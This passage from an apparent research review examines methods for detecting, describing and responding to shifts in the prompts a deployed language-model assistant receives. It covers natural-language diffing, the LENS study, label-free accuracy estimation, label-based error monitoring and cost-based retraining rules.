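On these measures, the two methods performed about equally well across three pairs of models. The language-model method gave more abstract descriptions, and a judge confirmed more of them on the original data. When the researchers compared two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for instance, both methods found that the newer version used more tables. The language-model method described tables that organise information, while the feature method reported more of the pipe and hyphen characters that draw tables in markdown. A direct count found tables in 0.7% of the older version's answers and 13.9% of the newer version's.

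Each method also found differences that the other missed. In a model trained to give risky financial advice, only the language-model method detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68. The feature method found more specific patterns, such as encouragement of aggressive growth strategies. The comparison did not cover costs, so the features may still be cheaper to use.

Both methods missed one planted behaviour. Researchers had trained a version of Google's Gemma to assume that the user is a woman. The model did this when asked what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to elicit the behaviour. Even on those 57, the altered model did not assume a female user significantly more often than the original. The failure was therefore due more to the choice of prompts than to a weakness in either method.

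The judge was inconsistent on this question too. Two answers advised modest clothing, "especially for women", but the judge marked only one of them as assuming a female user.

### From model answers to user prompts

Jiang et al. and Kempf et al. mainly compared models' answers, often to the same prompts. Their results may not apply to user traffic, where the prompts from October are not paired with prompts from March.

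Comparing two models' answers to the same prompt removes much of the random variation. If both models answer a question about a holiday in Morocco, any difference comes from the models or from randomness in their answers. Two unrelated prompts from different months differ in subject, language and length, and almost none of those differences reflect a change between the months.

The improved language-model method would need changes to run on unpaired prompts, because it starts by comparing two answers to the same prompt. An operator would have to show the model each month's prompts in groups, as Zhong and colleagues did in 2022. The feature method needs no pairs because it counts features in each text separately. Its film test used unpaired descriptions, but it compared genres rather than looking for a seven-point change in one kind of text.

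The number of prompts the proposer reads matters more for user traffic. A random sample of 100 prompts from each month will contain about five formula requests from March and twelve from October, but probably none of the fake-invoice prompts. A modern language model can often read all 2,000 prompts at once if they are short, but it may still fail to mention five unusual ones.

A goal such as "find new attempts to misuse the assistant" could make D5 more likely to report such attempts, but its verification step would reject the description, because even a perfect judge would find too few cases to reach a p-value of 0.001. For rare harms, the operator should pass the proposed description and its matching prompts to a reviewer instead of requiring a significant change in frequency.

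### Testing a plausible description

A language model asked to explain what changed may describe a difference even if nothing changed. Zhong and colleagues (2022) found that the trained proposer sometimes wrote unrelated descriptions or elaborated on a single text. To see how often this happens, the office can run its whole procedure on two random halves of the March prompts and count any difference that passes the final test as a false alarm.

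Testing many descriptions adds to the problem, as monitoring many features does. For 61,521 features, the Bonferroni limit on the p-value is 0.0000008. If one feature detected formula requests as accurately as the judge above, its p-value would be about 0.000008, ten times the limit, so the office would miss a change that it could easily detect with a category created beforehand.

Testing on held-out data avoids much of this loss. The office can search for descriptions in half of the prompts from each month and test a short list on the other half. With 500 prompts from each month and the same imperfect judge, the expected z-score for formula requests is about 3.2. If the office tests ten descriptions with a Bonferroni correction, the formula description has about a 64% chance of passing. If it tests all 60, the chance falls to about 43%, so it helps to discard duplicates and uninteresting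 descriptions first.

As in a permutation test, the office should keep each employee's prompts together, so that one heavy user's prompts cannot make the change look confirmed. It could also wait for the November prompts, but those would test whether the change lasted. If formula requests fell back to 5% in November, the description of October would still be correct.

The judge should see the prompts in random order and without dates, so it cannot favour the expected month. If a description concerns wording or format, a simple text search may be more reliable than the judge. Kempf and colleagues confirmed the increase in tables this way. Zhong and colleagues found in 2022 that their verifier was worse at recognising hyperlinks than a simple rule would be.

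A description can pass all of these tests and still be misleading. Zhong and colleagues give the example of women mentioning children or family more often than men in accounts of happy moments. This does not show that family matters more to women, because they may mention people of all kinds more often.

Suppose half of the office's formula requests and 10% of its other prompts are about the budget. The rise in formula requests alone would increase the share of prompts about the budget from 12% to 14.8%. "Is about the budget" would be a valid description, and a manager might conclude that the staff needed help with budgeting. The office can check this by recalculating V without the formula requests. The share is then 10% in both months, so the increase comes entirely from the rise in formula requests.

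## Whether a measured shift predicts worse answers

The methods so far can detect the rise in the office's formula requests, but they don't show whether the assistant's answers have become worse.

### Harmless, harmful and helpful shifts

The rise in formula prompts from 5% to 12% lowers the assistant's expected accuracy from 88.5% to 86.4%, because the assistant is worse at formulas than at other prompts. The reverse change would raise expected accuracy by the same amount, yet the chi-square test would give the same value. Accuracy would not change if the staff asked for fewer emails and more summaries and the assistant handled both equally well. A drift detector could raise an alarm in all three cases.

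Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* that alarms should distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones, whether they are covariate or label shifts. In one of their simulations, the same change in the mix of labels raised or lowered a classifier's error rate depending on the label mix the classifier was built for. They also tested a classifier on altered images of handwritten digits. Only moving the digit within the image consistently did harm, though it was arguably the mildest change to the human eye.

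The inputs alone cannot show which kind of shift has occurred. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proved that knowing the old inputs, their correct labels and all the new inputs is not enough to calculate a classifier's accuracy on the new inputs. The calculation also requires an assumption that determines the correct labels for the new inputs.

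The bank's chatbot from the first section shows why. Suppose 10% of prompts ask how to change the phone number on an account, 1 in 100 of those comes from a thief, and thieves ask nothing else. The chatbot helps everyone, so its only errors are its answers to thieves, which make up 0.1% of all prompts. Then the share of phone-number prompts rises to 19%. The new error rate depends on who sends these prompts, even if the prompts themselves are the same. If thieves still send 1 in 100 of them (covariate shift), the error rate is 0.19%. If the extra prompts come from new thieves while honest customers ask the same mix of questions as before (label shift), the error rate is 10.1%.

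### How LENS works

Seegmiller and Preum tested whether shifts in real prompts go together with worse answers. They call their framework LENS, for "LLM Evaluation under Natural prompt Shift". From WildChat they took 479,000 different English opening prompts, along with the answers that OpenAI's models had given, and divided them in three ways:

| Division | Groups | Training prompts per model | Pairs compared |
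|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 12 equal-sized periods, called months | 10,000 | 64 |
| User group | 8 groups, by date of first visit and prompts per day | 10,000 | 56 |
| Place | 9 cities or regions, such as Tokyo, Paris and California | 5,000 | 72 |

This gave 192 pairs, each with a training set and a test set from a different group. The pairs draw on 27 training sets. The researchers fine-tuned three base models (Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen2.5 14B) on each training set, for 81 models in all.

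Each pair consisted of a model trained on one group of prompts and an "oracle", the paper's term for a model trained on prompts from the group that supplied the test prompts. Both answered the same 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o chose the better answer or declared a tie. With three base models, this made 57,600 comparisons.

Seegmiller and Preum also measured the shift between the visiting model's training prompts and the test prompts. Besides MAUVE, which compares how the two sets are spread over clusters of embeddings, they used three measures:

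- The Δ-score is the chance that a random new prompt is at least as typical of the training prompts as a random training prompt is. It is 0.5 when there is no shift and lower when there is one.
- Perplexity measures how unexpected the new prompts are to the fine-tuned model, based on the probability it gives to each token.
- BLEU measures how many short word sequences the two sets share.

### Size of the shift and rate of losses

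These are averages over the three base models. For comparison, the researchers also measured the shift between random samples of WildChat, but they did not measure the loss rate of models trained on those samples.

| | Time | User group | Place | Random samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAUVE (lower means more shift) | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| Δ-score (lower means more shift) | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
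| Perplexity (higher means more shift) | 0.0100 | 0.0075 | 0.0186 | 0.0086 |
| BLEU (lower means more shift) | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0.57 |
| Visiting model lost | 44% | 87% | 88% | – |
| Visiting model won | 37% | 2% | 1% | – |
| Tie | 16% | 9% | 9% | – |

The perplexity figures must be on some other scale, because perplexity as the paper defines it cannot be below 1.

The abstract reports "large performance drops (73% average loss)", but this average combines very different results. For shifts over time, the visiting model lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%, which means it lost about 54% of those that had a winner. A model with no disadvantage would lose 50%. For shifts between user groups and between places, the visiting model lost 98% or more of the comparisons that had a winner.

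The size of the shift did not predict these differences. On all four measures, the shift between user groups was the smallest of the three, and on perplexity it was even smaller than the shift between random samples. Yet visiting models lost almost as often between user groups as between places, where the shift was by far the largest.

The measures were more useful within a single division. As the gap between training and test months grew, MAUVE showed more shift and the loss rate tended to rise. The shift between Tokyo and California was unusually small, and the model trained on Tokyo prompts lost 77% of the time on California prompts, compared with an average of 88% between places. But the MAUVE score for that pair was 0.54, the same as the average over time, where models tested on months they weren't trained on lost only 44% of the time. A MAUVE threshold chosen for one kind of shift is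 therefore unreliable for another.

### Overlapping months and repeated templates

Part of the contrast comes from the study's design. The home model for month 5 was trained on a random sample of prompts from months 0 to 5, so only about a sixth of them came from month 5 itself. If the visiting model was trained on months 0 to 2, about half of the home model's prompts came from those same months. In the comparisons between user groups and places, all of the home model's prompts came from the target group and none of the visiting model's did. The lower loss rate over time is therefore weak evidence that time matters less than who the users are.

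On average, training on the target group must have given models an advantage on that group. Differences in general quality between the models cannot explain the losses between groups, because each group's model was compared with other groups' models both on its own group and on theirs. A model that was simply better would have done better in both cases.

That advantage may come partly from repeated templates. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates, but prompts with the same long instructions and different messages at the end would remain. When they read 30 pairs of prompts from different user groups, they found variations of one such template several times among high-volume users. The template asks for a very short reply to a given message, with no introduction. A home model trained on many examples of it would learn what kind of answer to give.

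Templates are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Suppose visiting models always lost on templated prompts and did as well on other prompts as they did over time. Templates would then have to make up about 77% of test prompts to produce the loss rate between user groups, and about 95% to produce the win rate. Loss rates also varied little across pairs of groups, with a standard deviation of about four percentage points, even though low-volume users wrote much more varied prompts.

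Individual users could have a similar effect without using a template. The researchers split the training and test data by prompt, not by person, so a home model could learn from other prompts by the people who wrote the test prompts. A few people may account for much of the traffic from some places. The paper's two examples from Massachusetts both ask for a "vividly detailed" story, and two from Pennsylvania ask for scripts about college sports. Putting all of each person's prompts in either the training data or the test data would show how much this matters. A company whose customers return every week does benefit from learning their habits, but that benefit does not show that a change of topic makes answers worse.

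The loss rate measures how often the judge preferred the home model, not by how much. A visiting model could lose 88% of comparisons because its answers were slightly less well formatted each time. LENS also did not compare a model's answers before a shift with its answers after it, so the loss rate does not measure a decline in quality. The results are evidence about what an operator might gain by training on prompts from the new group.

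### Larger and more general models

The advantage of home models did not shrink when model size doubled. Between user groups, the visiting model lost 88% of the time with Qwen2.5 7B and 89% with Qwen2.5 14B. Between places, it lost 88% of the time with both. These results are only weak evidence about models many times larger.

The training data is probably a more important difference. The models in LENS learned to follow instructions using 5,000 or 10,000 prompts from a single period, user group or place. Developers of large general models use far more varied data, which probably includes most kinds of request. Seegmiller and Preum did not test training sets that deliberately mix groups, and they present the problem as most serious for specialised models with narrow user bases, such as those for customer service or medical dialogue.

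LENS is therefore most relevant to a company that fine-tunes a small model on its own logs. The office rents a general model, so it has little reason to expect losses like these when its staff change. It needs a way to measure whether the answers themselves have become worse.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Garg and colleagues estimate a classifier's accuracy on new data from its confidence. Their method, average thresholded confidence, has three steps:

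1. Give each reference example a score for the model's confidence, such as the probability of its chosen label.
2. Set a threshold so that the share of reference examples below it equals the model's known error rate.
3. Take the share of new examples below the same threshold as the estimated error rate.

The assistant got 115 of the 1,000 March prompts wrong, so the office would set the threshold just above the 115 least confident answers. If 140 October answers fell below it, the estimated accuracy would be 86%.

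In tests on images and text, the method was usually more accurate than earlier methods. Its average error was 1.6 percentage points on Amazon reviews from new sources and 7.1 on online comments. It did worse on image collections whose categories contained new subgroups, such as an unfamiliar kind of animal under a familiar label. With the better of two confidence scores, the average error was 6.6 to 18.3 points on these collections, compared with 4.2 to 10.3 when the subgroups were familiar.

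The method assumes that, after the shift, the share of answers with confidence above the threshold still matches the share that are correct. That assumption fails under concept drift. If the shop's chatbot keeps giving the old return period with the same confidence, the estimated accuracy does not change. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that most label-free methods assume the right answer to a given input stays the same. The reweighting that gave the office its estimate of 86.4% also makes this assumption.

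### Confidence in written answers

A language model gives a probability for every token but no single confidence score for the whole answer. In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) therefore measure the entropy at each token, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. They summarise each answer's entropy values in a few statistics, such as the average and maximum, and train a small model to predict from these whether the answer is right. They then estimate accuracy on a group of answers by averaging the predictions.

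They tested nine models of 3 to 20 billion parameters on ten sets of mathematics and science questions. When trained on one easy set and one very hard set, the method estimated accuracy on the other eight with average errors of 3 to 15 percentage points, depending on the model. The choice of training questions mattered more than the details of the method. With only one training set, the median error was 20 to 27 points. Across all combinations of training sets, the simpler method of Garg and colleagues, applied to the highest entropy in each answer, had a median error of 8 points, compared with 13 for the new method.

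The researchers then used 1,300 turns from real user conversations in 11 categories, with scores from an LLM judge in place of correct answers. For each category, they trained on the other ten and predicted its score. For four of the nine models, predictions and judge scores had a correlation of 0.79 to 0.91. For the other five, the correlation ranged from −0.22 to 0.54 and was not clearly different from zero. Success on science questions did not carry over to the user conversations. The smallest Ministral model's correlation fell from 0.98 to −0.22.

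An operator would therefore have to test the method on its own model and traffic, using some answers whose quality has been judged. It would have to repeat the test after changing the system's instructions or sampling settings, because either change can alter entropy without altering quality. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also found signs that the meaning of token probabilities changes from one dataset to another. Adding token probabilities to its confidence estimates helped on familiar data but made the estimates less reliable after a shift in language or subject.

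### Disagreement and estimated errors

Another label-free approach measures how often slightly different versions of a model disagree. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) train a classifier whose last layer gives a range of plausible outputs instead of a single one. They draw many sets of predictions from that range, compare each set with the classifier's usual answers, and record the largest share of inputs on which any set differs. They repeat this on held-out reference data to find how much disagreement is normal. The monitor raises an alarm when disagreement on new data exceeds nearly all of the reference values.

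The method is meant to ignore harmless shifts, since the versions should still agree about inputs that are new but easy. The guarantee depends on assumptions about the shift and the correct labels. If all the versions make the same mistake, there is no disagreement to detect. The method requires control over the model's last layer, so the office could use it on a safety classifier it trained itself, but not on a rented assistant.

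*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) replaces true errors with a second model's estimates and calibrates an alarm threshold to allow for imperfect estimates. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), Zhang, Cai and colleagues object that label-free monitors depend on hard-to-check assumptions about the model's calibration and typically need large samples. Their method avoids those assumptions by using a few true labels.

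### Tracking the error rate with labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas had already shown how to monitor the error rate directly when some correct labels become available, even after a delay. The operator calculates an upper bound U on the error rate in the reference set and chooses a tolerable increase ε. As labelled live cases arrive, the operator updates a lower bound L on the live error rate and raises an alarm when

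L > U + ε

Like a betting test, the lower bound remains valid however often someone checks it. If the increase stays within the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most δ, which the operator chooses. The method needs no assumption about the kind of shift, so it also detects changes in the correct answers. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected detection delay of a related method is shorter when the harm is greater.

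The office's error rate in March was 11.5%. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations with 1,000 reference examples, U was about 2.5 points above the measured rate. The same gap here would put U at 14%, and a tolerance of three points would then put the alarm level at 17%. The expected error rate in October is 13.6%, so the rise in formula requests should not set off an alarm. If the error rate jumped to 25%, the office would probably need to grade a few hundred October answers to detect the change.

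If conditions keep changing, the method tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long period with few errors can hide a recent increase. Suppose the assistant kept its March error rate for the first 1,000 graded answers and then got 25% of later answers wrong. The average would not pass 17% until the office had graded almost 700 more. Starting a new test at every step avoids this problem, but then the guarantee covers only the average time between false alarms.

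### Combining a judge with a few human labels

Grading hundreds of answers by hand is expensive. Zhang and colleagues reduce the number by having a model grade many answers and using a few human labels to correct its mistakes. In its simplest form, the estimate is

error rate = model's rate on the unlabelled answers + (human rate − model's rate on the labelled answers)

Suppose an LLM judge marks 10% of 1,000 October answers as wrong. In another 100 October answers, people find 14 errors, and the judge catches nine of them without marking any correct answers as wrong. The corrected estimate of the error rate is 10 + (14 − 9) = 15%. Its standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for the 100 human labels alone. Using the judge therefore reduces the standard error about as much as adding another 110 human labels would.

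The estimate is correct on average however bad the judge is, but a poor judge makes it less precise. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested the same principle with several judges at once. The method's guarantee held when the judges were biased, when they tended to make the same mistakes, and when all of them failed together on about 8% of cases. The method also needed fewer human labels than the alternatives.

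These guarantees hold only if the human labels are correct and come from a random sample of current traffic. Thumbs-up ratings do not qualify, because they come only from the few users who choose to give them. A company whose engineers are not allowed to read prompts, as at Microsoft, may be unable to collect suitable labels.

Reusing old labels is risky because the share of approved answers that are correct can change. Suppose the office's judge approves 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. In March, 97% of approved answers were correct. If the assistant's accuracy fell to 70%, only 91% of approved answers would be correct, and an estimate that used the March figure would be too high. Lee and colleagues warn against corrections that assume this share stays fixed. Corrections based on the judge's error rates avoid this problem if those rates are the same on the new prompts.

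### Declines in one kind of request

A monitor of overall quality can miss a decline that affects only some requests. Li simulated a quality drop that affected a single topic and that a cheap judge did not detect. The monitor used that judge to score every answer and a stronger judge to score a sample. When Li combined all topics, the monitor never detected a mild drop, even when the stronger judge scored 30% of answers. Monitoring each topic separately detected the drop with the same number of scores from the stronger judge, though not in every run.

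In the office, a fall in accuracy on formula requests from 60% to 20% would lower overall October accuracy by less than five points. A random sample of 100 graded answers would include only about 12 formula requests. If the office instead graded 50 formula answers, it would expect about 10 to be correct, compared with 30 in March, a difference far too large to be chance.

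## Whether explained shifts have improved testing and retraining

The office now knows that formula requests have risen from 5% to 12% and that the assistant answers them worse than other prompts, but it still has to choose a response. *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts* (2022) notes that whoever investigates the alarm usually makes this choice, and argues that understanding a shift helps that person limit its harm more efficiently. The table compares the office's options after an alarm alone with its options after learning of the rise in formula requests.

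| Decision | After a bare alarm | After the description |
|---|---|---|
| Which test prompts to write | Grade a random sample of new prompts | Add formula prompts and keep the rest |
| Which training data to collect | Collect recent prompts of every kind | Collect good answers to formula requests |
| When to retrain | Guess how much the shift costs | Estimate the cost from accuracy on formulas, and ask the accountants whether the new work will last |
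| Whether to change something else | No indication of where to look | Check the assistant's instructions, the documents it retrieves and its link to the spreadsheet program |

A description of the shift can save a lot of grading. The March test set has only 50 formula prompts, so the measured accuracy of 60% on them has a standard error of about seven points. Grading another 150 formula prompts would halve that error. With the description, testers can select those prompts directly instead of grading a random sample of about 1,250 prompts from October traffic to get that many.

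A description of the shift is less useful if engineers are allowed to read the prompts, because someone who read 100 random prompts from each month might notice the change without any tool.

### Test scores on prompts that match live traffic

At Microsoft, where engineers may not read the prompts, labels changed how a team tested its product. After the old, hand-made Excel test set scored only 0.284 for alignment, Levit and colleagues used the labels to generate a set that matched live traffic. An LLM judge then scored the product's documents for both sets from 1 to 5. Accuracy fell from 4.29 on the old set to 3.71 on the new one, and reliability fell from 3.85 to 3.44. The average fall across the judge's scores was about 0.3.

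Levit and colleagues conclude that the old test set inflated the scores. This is plausible, but a language model wrote the new prompts, and they may be harder for reasons unrelated to the mix of tasks, such as missing details that a real user would supply. The team could check this by generating prompts with the old set's mix of labels. If those also scored about 3.7, the mix would not explain the drop in scores. Grading a sample of live documents would show which test set gives the more realistic score, but the team reports no such grades.

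The team built its prompt generator because of the poor match, and the system now produces new test prompts every week. The paper does not report whether the new tests improved the product.

### Excel features missing from the model's input

Labels also contributed to a change in a Microsoft product that answers questions about Excel files. Among about 1,170 rated questions, Levit and colleagues found that each group of questions labelled as depending on formulas, filters, charts or cell formatting received more thumbs-down ratings than average.

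None of these differences was statistically significant by itself. The combined z-score would be about 2.5 if the labels were independent, but one question can have several labels, so the evidence is weaker. The paper also reports the overall rating inconsistently, as 29.5% negative in one place and 26.8% positive in another.

The engineers then inspected the text version of each workbook that the product passes to the model and found that it left out some features to save space. They restored formulas, filter and sort settings, data validation rules and merged cells, and tried the new version on five failed questions of each kind from a separate set.

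| Answer depends on | z-score for extra thumbs-down ratings | Failures fixed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 1.49 | 3 of 5 | 15% to 95% |
| Filter or sort setting | 1.77 | 2 of 5 | 5% to 85% |
| Chart | 1.15 | 1 of 5 | 1% to 72% |
| Cell formatting | 0.57 | 2 of 5 | 5% to 85% |

Overall, the change fixed 8 of 20 failures, with a confidence interval of 19% to 64%. Because a model's answers vary, some of these failures might have disappeared if the engineers had asked the old version again. One chart question improved even though charts were not among the restored features. The paper reports neither a rerun of the old version nor a check on whether the longer input worsened answers that users had liked.

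On questions from public spreadsheet benchmarks, accuracy rose by 16.7 to 55.6 points, which makes it more likely that the change helped. These samples may be small, though, because the two figures are about one sixth and five ninths, fractions with small denominators.

The repair makes sense regardless of the statistics, because a model cannot identify which rows a filter hides if its input omits the filter. How much the labels contributed is much less certain. The team created these four labels because it knew that many questions depend on such features, and an engineer with the same knowledge could have inspected the input directly. No second team tried to find the fault without the labels. The labels also described failures at a single point in time, not a change in what users asked.

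### Descriptions as a guide to training data

The evidence that descriptions help in choosing training data is better, though it comes from benchmarks. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to describe the skill that each test question requires, groups similar skills into a tree, and picks out branches where the tested model does poorly. For example, GPT-4o mini answered 75.1% of questions about combinations and arrangements correctly, but only 49.1% of those that apply trigonometry to geometry.

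The researchers then had a language model write new training questions, guided either by these weaknesses or by a general description of the MATH benchmark. Training Llama 3.1 8B on the questions based on weaknesses raised its MATH accuracy 2.5 times as much as training it on the same number of questions based on the general description. EvalTree also did better than a version of natural-language diffing that compared questions the model had failed with those it had answered correctly.

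Training on questions taken directly from the benchmark worked almost as well as using EvalTree. Zeng and colleagues call that comparison unfair because those questions came from the same distribution as the test. But an operator wants training data that matches live traffic, so that match is a legitimate advantage. A company that is allowed to train on its users' prompts might therefore gain little from describing them first.

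*Learn from Weaknesses* (2026) reports a similar result for AI agents that operate computer programs. In some domains, training on tasks aimed at the agent's observed failures worked better than training on tasks generated without regard to them.

Both studies describe what a model does badly, whereas a drift report describes what has become more common. An operator needs to know both. If summary requests had doubled instead of formula requests, a team guided only by the shift would collect examples of a task the assistant already does well.

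Knowing why a model's errors increased can also help in choosing a fix. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits a drop in performance into the part caused by a new mix of inputs and the part caused by a new relation between inputs and answers. In case studies with census data, it uses this split to choose between reweighting old data, adding a missing variable and collecting new data.

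### When retraining pays

Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, gives a simple rule for when to retrain:

probability of a real shift > cost of retraining unnecessarily / cost of keeping an outdated model

In Katz's example, retraining costs about $1,000 and outdated forecasts cost $500 a day, so retraining is worthwhile if the model would otherwise stay outdated for more than two days. This assumes the shift is certain. If its probability were 50%, the break-even time would be four days.

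Suppose fine-tuning the office's own model would cost $3,000 and each wrong answer costs $20 of staff time. If fine-tuning raised accuracy on formula requests from 60% to 80%, it would prevent 24 errors among 120 requests a month. The office would save $480 a month and recover the $3,000 in just over six months. If formula requests fell back to 50 a month, the office would save only $200 a month and take 15 months to recover it.

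Adding a guide to spreadsheet functions to the assistant's instructions may be a better remedy because it is cheaper. It might cost $300. Even if it raised accuracy only to 70%, it would save $240 a month and pay for itself in just over five weeks. An alarm that doesn't explain the shift gives the office too little information to compare these options.

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, extend the calculation to a series of decisions:

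total cost = eN × (α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in each period)

Here e is the cost of one error, N is the number of predictions per period, and α is the cost of one retraining divided by eN. For the office, eN is $20,000 a month, so α is 0.15. The researchers also prove that the best plan never includes more than T − √(α/L) retrainings in T periods, where L is the largest change in error rate that one more period of data can make. If L is one percentage point, the office's limit is eight retrainings a year, which is too high to help much.

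One study tested a method that forecasts the error rates of the current model and of possible retrained ones, and retrains if that lowers a cautious estimate of the total cost. On electricity price data, the study compared this method with retraining whenever a drift detector called ADWIN raised an alarm. ADWIN triggered one retraining on average, whether retraining was cheap or expensive. The best plan in hindsight retrained 5.6 times when retraining was cheap and never when it was expensive, while the new method retrained 2.5 times when it was cheap and 0.1 times when it was expensive. The new method had the lowest overall cost on six of seven datasets, none of which involved a language model. On the seventh, an earlier method that also considers costs did slightly better.

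An alarm may even be worse than a calendar. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, ran 3,933 simulations in which each policy had a limited number of retrainings. One policy followed a fixed schedule, one retrained when recent errors passed a threshold, and one used ADWIN to detect a change in the error rate. These are the average accuracies after the change on artificial data, for a model that learned nothing between retrainings:

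| Type of change | Fixed schedule | Error threshold | ADWIN | No retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt | 70.3% | 61.8% | 61.4% | 48.9% |
| Gradual | 71.2% | 61.4% | 55.2% | 50.1% |
| Recurring | 56.0% | 60.1% | 57.8% | 52.5% |

Random fluctuations before the change triggered most of the error-threshold policy's retrainings, while ADWIN missed many gradual changes. The alarms' small advantage on recurring changes could be due to chance.

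The simulations favoured the schedule in one respect, because the change always came halfway through, when the schedule still had about half of its retrainings left. Dasari also used a simple linear classifier and assumed that the correct answer for each input was available immediately. When the model learned from each new example, the retraining policy made almost no difference.

Alarms based on inputs can cause further waste. Dasari examined a fraud dataset in which 190 of 428 features had clearly shifted, but the shift did not consistently reduce accuracy.

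*Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) describes a program that learns when to fine-tune a model. The program outperformed several simple policies, including a fixed schedule with the same number of updates, so its advantage over that schedule did not come from retraining more often.

Retraining can also do harm if the shift comes from faulty data. Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested a policy that can retrain the model, alert a person or restore the previous model. Before the real change, it retrained only an eighth to a third as often as a policy that followed every alarm. But when retraining was cheap, frequent retraining worked better. At higher costs, the new policy beat three simpler ones at once on only four of 13 data streams, and only within a limited range of costs. On a stream with corrupted data, it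 also did worse than retraining, even though the researchers had designed the option to restore the old model for that situation.

A description of a shift could help a person recognise that a software fault caused it. If a software update attached the same spreadsheet to every office prompt, a drift detector would report a large shift. The description "Every prompt now contains the same table" would help staff trace the shift to the update, and they would repair the software instead of retraining the model.

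### Models refreshed on live traffic

Companies update language models using live traffic, but mostly without waiting for a drift alarm. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Each release supplied conversations for training the next version. In seven-day experiments with randomly chosen users, seven of the eight versions released to the public increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on one measure.

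The team used named categories to choose the training data, sampling conversations by language, user intention and other properties so that the mix matched live traffic or a chosen target. The new versions also benefited from human ratings and rewritten answers, so the experiments show that the whole process increased engagement, but not how much recent traffic or the categories contributed. LENS gives some reason to expect that training on the target users' prompts helps, at least for small models.

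Cursor, which makes a programming tool, retrains its model on a much shorter cycle. Its *real time rl for composer* describes collecting billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current model, turning them into training signals and producing a new version every five hours. With updates this frequent, Cursor has little need for an alarm to signal when one is due.

*SHERLOCK* (2025), a system for managing risk in online shopping, starts a new round of fine-tuning when a seven-day average of its main performance measure falls 5% below the level where it stabilized after the last update. Over 90 days, performance recovered after these updates and rose above its earlier level. Experts were adding corrected cases throughout, so updating on a fixed schedule might have produced the same improvement.

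NVIDIA used descriptions of failures to guide an update to an assistant for its employees. In *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025) examined 495 thumbs-down ratings of the assistant. In 26 cases, the assistant sent the question to the wrong component. For instance, it sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the component for public holidays instead of the one for company policies. The team estimated that another 3.2% of the failures came from rewording the question incorrectly.

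The team fine-tuned smaller models for both routing and rewording. The new routing model was three times as fast but no more accurate, at 96%. Rewording accuracy rose from 73.8% to 77.5% on about 500 artificial questions, which a language model had generated from only four real examples. The two named problems accounted for less than 9% of the complaints.

| Study | Model | Trigger for the update | Use of descriptions |
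|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Meta's AI characters | Repeated development cycle | Balanced the training data |
| Cursor | Programming model | Five-hour cycle | None in the trigger |
| *SHERLOCK* | Shopping-risk model | Fall in performance | None in the trigger |
| Shukla and colleagues | NVIDIA's employee assistant | Named failures in complaints | Chose which steps to fine-tune |

In none of these cases did a description of an input shift trigger the update.

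### An experiment with and without descriptions

No published study appears to compare the decisions of teams given a description of an input shift with those of teams given only an alarm. The closest experiment is in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024), which used flight simulator data. A shift raised the model's mean squared error from 0.17 to between 0.77 and 0.89. Retraining with equal weight on all examples reduced the error somewhat, but identifying the type of shift and applying the matching remedy reduced it more. However, the researchers had decided in advance which remedy suited each type, whereas an operator would have to work that out without such guidance.

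People may also draw the wrong conclusion from a good tool's output. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) used software to find groups of examples on which a model might fail, asked people to describe those groups, and checked whether the model did worse on examples that fit their descriptions. Few earlier studies had made that check.

A similar experiment could test descriptions of shifts:

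1. Researchers prepare several versions of a product's traffic. One contains more of a task the model does badly, one contains more of a task it does well, one has a software fault that alters the prompts, and one has no change.
2. They randomly assign engineers to three groups. All receive the same alarm, but the second group also receives random prompts from before and after the change, and the third receives those prompts and a description.
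3. Every engineer has the same time, computing budget and number of human grades. Each may write tests, collect data, retrain the model, change its instructions or do nothing.
4. Graders who do not know the groups score the resulting products on later prompts that no engineer has seen. The researchers then subtract the cost of each response.

The second group is essential because reading a few prompts may be enough without a description. If privacy rules forbid reading prompts, the researchers would compare only the group that gets the alarm with the group that gets the description. A fourth group could receive a plausible but false description, to measure how often engineers act on one without checking it.

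The experiment would need many engineers. If their results had a standard deviation of four percentage points, detecting an average benefit of two points would take about 64 engineers per group (80% power at the 5% level). About 34 engineers in total would be enough if each handled one shift with a description and a comparable shift without one, and if the difference between the two results also had a standard deviation of four points.

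A company with many products could run a simpler version during normal work by attaching a description to a random half of its alarms. After a few months, it would compare error rates and costs between the two halves. It should also count how often each half led to retraining, since descriptions might improve results only because engineers retrain more often when they receive them.

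## Whether explained shifts have improved safety decisions

The fake-invoice prompts require different decisions from the formula requests. The office might tighten its safety classifier, suspend an account or warn the finance department. It has only five prompts as evidence, but a single successful fraud could cost more than a month of wrong formulas.

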